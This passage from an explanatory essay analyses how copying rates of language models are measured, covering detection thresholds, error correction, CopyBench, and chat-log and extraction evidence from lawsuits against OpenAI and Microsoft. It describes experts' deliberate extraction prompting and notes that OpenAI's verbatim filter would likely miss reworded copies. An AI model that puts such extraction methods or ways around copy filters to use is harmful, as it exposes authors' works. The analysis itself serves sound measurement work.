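The newer model scores 0.28 higher on the novel in question but only 0.05 higher on the control, leaving 0.23 that general improvement doesn't explain. This assumes that general improvement would have raised both scores equally. The 0.23 also includes anything the newer model learned from reviews and summaries. If the novel is a classic, every capable older model probably had access to it.

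If both models' probabilities are available, an outsider can also compare how likely each model is to produce a particular output. If that probability is 10⁻³ for the newer model and 10⁻⁹ for the older one, k must be at least 20 when the older model is used as the safe one. But no number of such comparisons can establish an upper limit on k, because the definition covers every prompt and output.

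Authors can also run a small version of the *Hubble* experiment on works they haven't yet published. A novelist could write two versions of 20 minor details, such as whether a character is paid with a ham or a goose, toss a coin for each to decide which version to print, and keep the other secret. If a later model favored the printed version of at least 17 details, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 800. The result would show that the novel, or another text that repeats its details, had influenced the model.

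## From similarity scores to rates of copying

A similarity score describes one output and one source work. To estimate how often a model copies, researchers score many outputs, count those above a threshold and divide by the total. The result depends on the threshold, how rare copying is, and which outputs they include.

### Setting a threshold

*CopyShield* sets a threshold by scoring pairs of works that are known not to match, and testers can do the same. They can sort the scores and choose a value that only a small share exceeds, which avoids assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. With 1,000 such pairs, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Scoring known copies then shows how many real matches the threshold misses.

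In this invented example, a tester tries three thresholds on 1,000 unrelated pairs and 100 known retellings. The detector then checks 100,000 new stories, of which 100 are really retellings:

| Threshold | Unrelated pairs above it | Known retellings above it | New stories flagged | Share of flagged stories that are retellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% | 10,080 | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 70% | 1,069 | 6.5% |
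| 0.7 | 0.1% | 40% | 140 | 29% |

The true rate is 0.1%, but a tester who reported the share of flagged stories as the rate would get 10%, 1.1% or 0.14%. The last figure is close only because the 60 missed matches partly offset the 100 false ones.

If the error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Recall is the share of real matches that the detector finds:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

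At the middle threshold, this gives (0.01069 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is right. But the false-positive rate of 1% comes from only ten pairs, and another sample could easily have given 0.7% or 1.3%. The corrected rate would then be 0.5% or negative. The correction is of little use when copying is much rarer than false matches.

The unrelated pairs also have to resemble the works in question. Two detective stories are more alike than a detective story and a sea novel, so a threshold based on mixed genres would flag too much detective fiction. Comparing each output with many works also increases the chance of a false match. If errors were independent and each comparison had a 1% false-positive rate, about 88% of outputs would falsely match at least one book in a set of 212.

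Lawyers may prefer a threshold that produces few false matches, even if it misses many real ones. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes one used by news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* group ask for judgment only on articles that share a run of 16 words with a copy in the companies' datasets and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in that copy, and they leave the rest to a jury. This is a sensible way to pick clear cases, but a count based on it would underestimate how many articles the companies had copied.

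### When most flagged events are false

CopyBench shows how much the rarity of copying matters. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.89 for its event detector, which means that 11% of all its yes-or-no decisions were wrong. Together with its recall of 87% and its 32% share of false detections, this implies a false-positive rate. If π is the share of listed events that were really present in the annotated stories, then:

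false detections = 0.87π × (0.32 / 0.68) = 0.409π

missed events = 0.13π

0.409π + 0.13π = 0.11, so π ≈ 0.204

false-positive rate = (0.409 × 0.204) / (1 − 0.204) ≈ 0.105

About 20% of the events in the annotated sample were present, and the detector wrongly flagged about 10.5% of the absent ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 events, of which only 1% are present. At the same error rates, it would flag 87 of the 100 present events and about 1,040 of the 9,900 absent ones. Only about 8% of the flagged events would be present, compared with 68% in the annotated sample.

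CopyBench's results suggest that the false-positive rate differs outside that sample. If the detector made independent errors at a rate of 10.5% on a list of 19 events, about 4% of stories containing none of the events would reach the threshold of five. Only 0.2% of Llama 2 7B's stories reached it. A false-positive rate of 5% could by itself account for all of these, so the detector probably made fewer errors on that model's stories. The annotated stories may have been harder because many stayed close to the novels and included events that nearly matched the list. Even at a 5% false-positive rate, only 15% of flagged events would be real if 1% of the events checked were present.

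### What ordinary users receive

A rate of copying can measure how often ordinary users receive copied text, how much text a determined tester can extract, or how many works a model reproduces at all. These quantities can differ enormously.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and searched for the outputs in a large collection of web text. Up to 15% of the text belonged to snippets of at least 50 characters that also appeared online, and some outputs appeared there in full. People's writing on the same tasks overlapped much less. The comparison with people is needed because any fluent writer repeats some common phrases, but it doesn't show which works the chatbots' extra overlap came from.

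Those chatbots are now old. More recent evidence comes from the lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, although the models at issue there also date from 2020 to 2024. Before the parties filed their motions in September 2026, experts for both sides had searched real conversations for passages from the plaintiffs' works. Most of the results are public only as the defendants describe them, in OpenAI's two briefs and Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026):

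| Works | Conversations searched | Matches | Rate | Expert for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 24 | 0.00012% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Books | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 14 | 0.00007% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Books | 108 million (ChatGPT) | 31 | 0.00003% | Authors | OpenAI |
| Books | 8.2 million (Copilot) | 24 | 0.00029% | Authors | Microsoft |

OpenAI gives rates for the news publishers' experts that range from 0.000002% for *The Intercept* to 0.00011% for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group. These rates can't all come from the same sample. A single match in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, so *The Intercept*'s expert must have searched more than 20 million. But 0.00011% of 108 million conversations would be about 119 matches, and all the parties' experts together identified only 68 in that many conversations in their opening reports. Each rate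 also covers only one publisher's articles, and a publisher with fewer articles should have fewer matches.

All these rates are far below the 15% that Aerni and colleagues found, but they don't conflict with it because they measure something different. Aerni and colleagues measured the share of text that matched snippets of about ten words from a large part of the web. The experts measured the share of conversations that contained longer passages from particular works.

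The minimum length for a match can change the count considerably. Of the 14 book matches that OpenAI's expert found, 12 were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The usual memorization test, which has a minimum of roughly 37 words, would have counted only those two. A lower minimum would probably have added more short matches.

The choice of denominator matters as much. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million outputs, so the rate for books would be about five times lower if measured per output. Most conversations presumably had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works. If, say, one in 1,000 concerned a news article, the 24 news matches would amount to 0.12% of those conversations. Even at the overall rate of 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 matches.

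A match in a chat log also isn't necessarily memorization, because the user may have pasted the passage into the prompt or ChatGPT may have found it on the web. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 cases. OpenAI uses this finding to argue that it hadn't concealed where the text came from, but the finding doesn't show how the text reached the output.

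### The plaintiffs' side

The plaintiffs dispute whether the logs are a fair sample. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied passages (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Adding these to the 20 million gives 108 million, so the larger sample probably includes these older conversations. The authors' experts found a lower rate of copying in the larger sample than OpenAI's expert found in the smaller one, even though the older conversations would probably contain more copying. But the authors' experts may have used stricter criteria, so the lower rate isn't good evidence that the filter made no difference.

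In a July motion, The New York Times (2026) and other news publishers accused OpenAI of failing to preserve output logs. They asked the court to find that the logs show substantial and systematic regurgitation, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. PPC Land reports that the publishers are for now seeking judgment on outputs against Microsoft alone, because they consider the claim against OpenAI premature until the court decides that motion. If logs with more copying than the rest are missing, rates measured from the remaining logs are too low. A finding imposed as a sanction would settle whether regurgitation was substantial and systematic for the purposes of the lawsuit, but it would not provide a measured rate of copying.

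The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) asserts that the models reproduce the authors' books to users, but redactions cover nearly all the evidence under that heading, so the public version gives no rate of its own. It also quotes an OpenAI presentation as saying that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text. The quotation supports the claim that training encourages memorization, but it doesn't indicate how often users receive memorized text.

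In October 2026, the plaintiffs withdrew a study they had cited. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded the study, and that the court granted OpenAI's motion on the matter. OpenAI doesn't name the study or describe its subject there, so it's unclear whether the withdrawal affects any evidence about copying rates.

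The court has not yet weighed these figures. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported in September that Stein was expected to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the publishers' case should go to trial.

### What zero matches can show

In a separate test, OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles and found no verbatim copying in more than 68,000 outputs. Zero matches doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate is r and the n outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no match is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

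r ≈ 3 / n

The limit would be about 0.004% if the 68,000 outputs were independent, but there were about 96 for each article. If the model hasn't memorized an article, asking about it another 95 times reveals nothing about the other articles. Counting each article once gives a limit of 3/710, or about 0.4%.

The 0.004% is an upper limit on how often prompts like these produce a copy, assuming that repeated outputs are independent. The 0.4% is an upper limit on the share of articles from which about 96 such prompts would produce a copy. The publishers say that the companies infringed about 10.8 million works, so the test can't rule out that ordinary prompts would reproduce passages from more than 40,000 of them.

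In the Copilot logs, the rate of copying also depends on whether we count outputs or works. According to Microsoft, the authors' expert, Shawn Shan, found no matches in the logs for 202 of the authors' 212 books. The other 10 books (4.7%) had at least one match, but only 0.00029% of conversations contained one. An author wants to know whether their book is among the 10, while a company deciding whether to improve its filter may care more about the share of conversations with a match.

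### What deliberate testing can extract

Shan also tried to extract the books directly. Microsoft reports that he made about 5.3 million attempts, giving OpenAI's models passages hundreds of words long, and that fewer than 1% of the attempts produced a match of 30 words. According to OpenAI, the longest match was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. Microsoft concludes that memorization is "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality".

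That is a reasonable conclusion about ordinary use, since few people paste in several hundred words of a novel and ask for the next page. It is a much weaker conclusion about what the models stored. A run of 1,899 words can't plausibly be a coincidence, and a little under 1% of 5.3 million attempts would still be tens of thousands of matches. The percentage also depends partly on which prompts the tester chooses, because adding a million prompts with no real chance of a match would lower it without changing how much text the model could produce.

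The share of each work that testers extract in a fixed number of attempts is more informative. OpenAI reports two such results for news. Its expert used more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles and extracted 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three groups of publishers used over 250 million prompts, some with models and settings not available in ChatGPT. They extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. Where they extracted any text, it made up less than 4.4% of the work on average.

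The 2.3% is an average over all the articles tested, while the 4.4% leaves out works that yielded nothing, so the two aren't directly comparable. Averaged over all of the publishers' works, the 4.4% would fall to at most 0.026 × 0.044, or about 0.11%. OpenAI's expert therefore extracted about 20 times as much per article as the publishers' experts did. One possible reason is that he used about 500 prompts per article, whereas 250 million prompts spread over 10 million works would average only about 25 each. But he tested only 19 articles, so one or two heavily memorized ones could account for most of his average.

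### Paraphrases and summaries

All these counts cover only matching words. The plaintiffs also object to close summaries and paraphrases, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a rate for those alongside its counts of matching text. If an expert has measured that rate, the result may be in the sealed material.

Judges Stein and McMahon have let claims proceed over a detailed summary of a novel and over texts that closely track news articles, although OpenAI argues that summaries of news don't matter because nobody owns the facts. A search for 30 matching words could miss both the novel summary and the texts that track articles.

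The verbatim rate in the logs is an especially poor guide to paraphrase because OpenAI's safeguards were designed to remove verbatim copying. OpenAI trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and added a Bloom filter, a compact structure that quickly checks whether a piece of text is on a stored list. The list contains passages that the models were likely to repeat, according to internal tests. This kind of filter can stop a copied sentence but would probably let a reworded one through, as Ippolito and colleagues found with near-verbatim text.

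Measuring paraphrase in the same logs would be possible but difficult. Suppose 2,400 of the 20 million conversations contain a close paraphrase, 100 times as many as contained a verbatim match from the news articles. A detector that finds 80% of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 1,920 real cases and about 20,000 false ones. Human readers who checked 1,000 of the flagged conversations could expect to confirm about 88, enough for a rough estimate of how many flagged cases are real.

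Finding the 480 missed cases by reading unflagged conversations would be impractical, because only about one conversation in 42,000 would contain one. The testers could instead insert paraphrases they had written themselves and measure what share the detector found. This works only if the inserted paraphrases are as hard to detect as a model's own.

### Reporting a rate

Anyone reporting a rate of copying should state:

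- what counts as a match, and how often the method misses real matches and makes false ones on similar material;
- which model the testers used, with what settings and filters;
- who wrote the prompts, whether they named or quoted the source works, and how many attempts they allowed;
- whether the rate is a share of outputs, conversations, prompts or works, and how many of each there were;
- which source works the testers checked, and how they chose them;
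- how uncertain the rate is, allowing for repeated outputs about the same work;
- how often similar outputs would occur without training on those works;
- who paid for the study.

A report on plots like Osgood's might read:

> The model wrote 10,000 comic village stories from prompts that named no author or book. The detector flagged 150 as retellings of one of 50 published stories, chosen at random from a library catalogue. Readers who had not seen the scores confirmed 12 of the 150 as retellings. The detector had found 16 of 20 retellings inserted as a test, so the estimated total is 15 retellings, or 0.15% of outputs. The 12 confirmed cases involve 3 of the 50 stories. The same procedure gave an estimate of 5 retellings for a similar model trained without those stories.

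In this invented case, training on the published stories would account for about 10 of the 15 retellings. With numbers this small, the true figure could easily be half or twice that.
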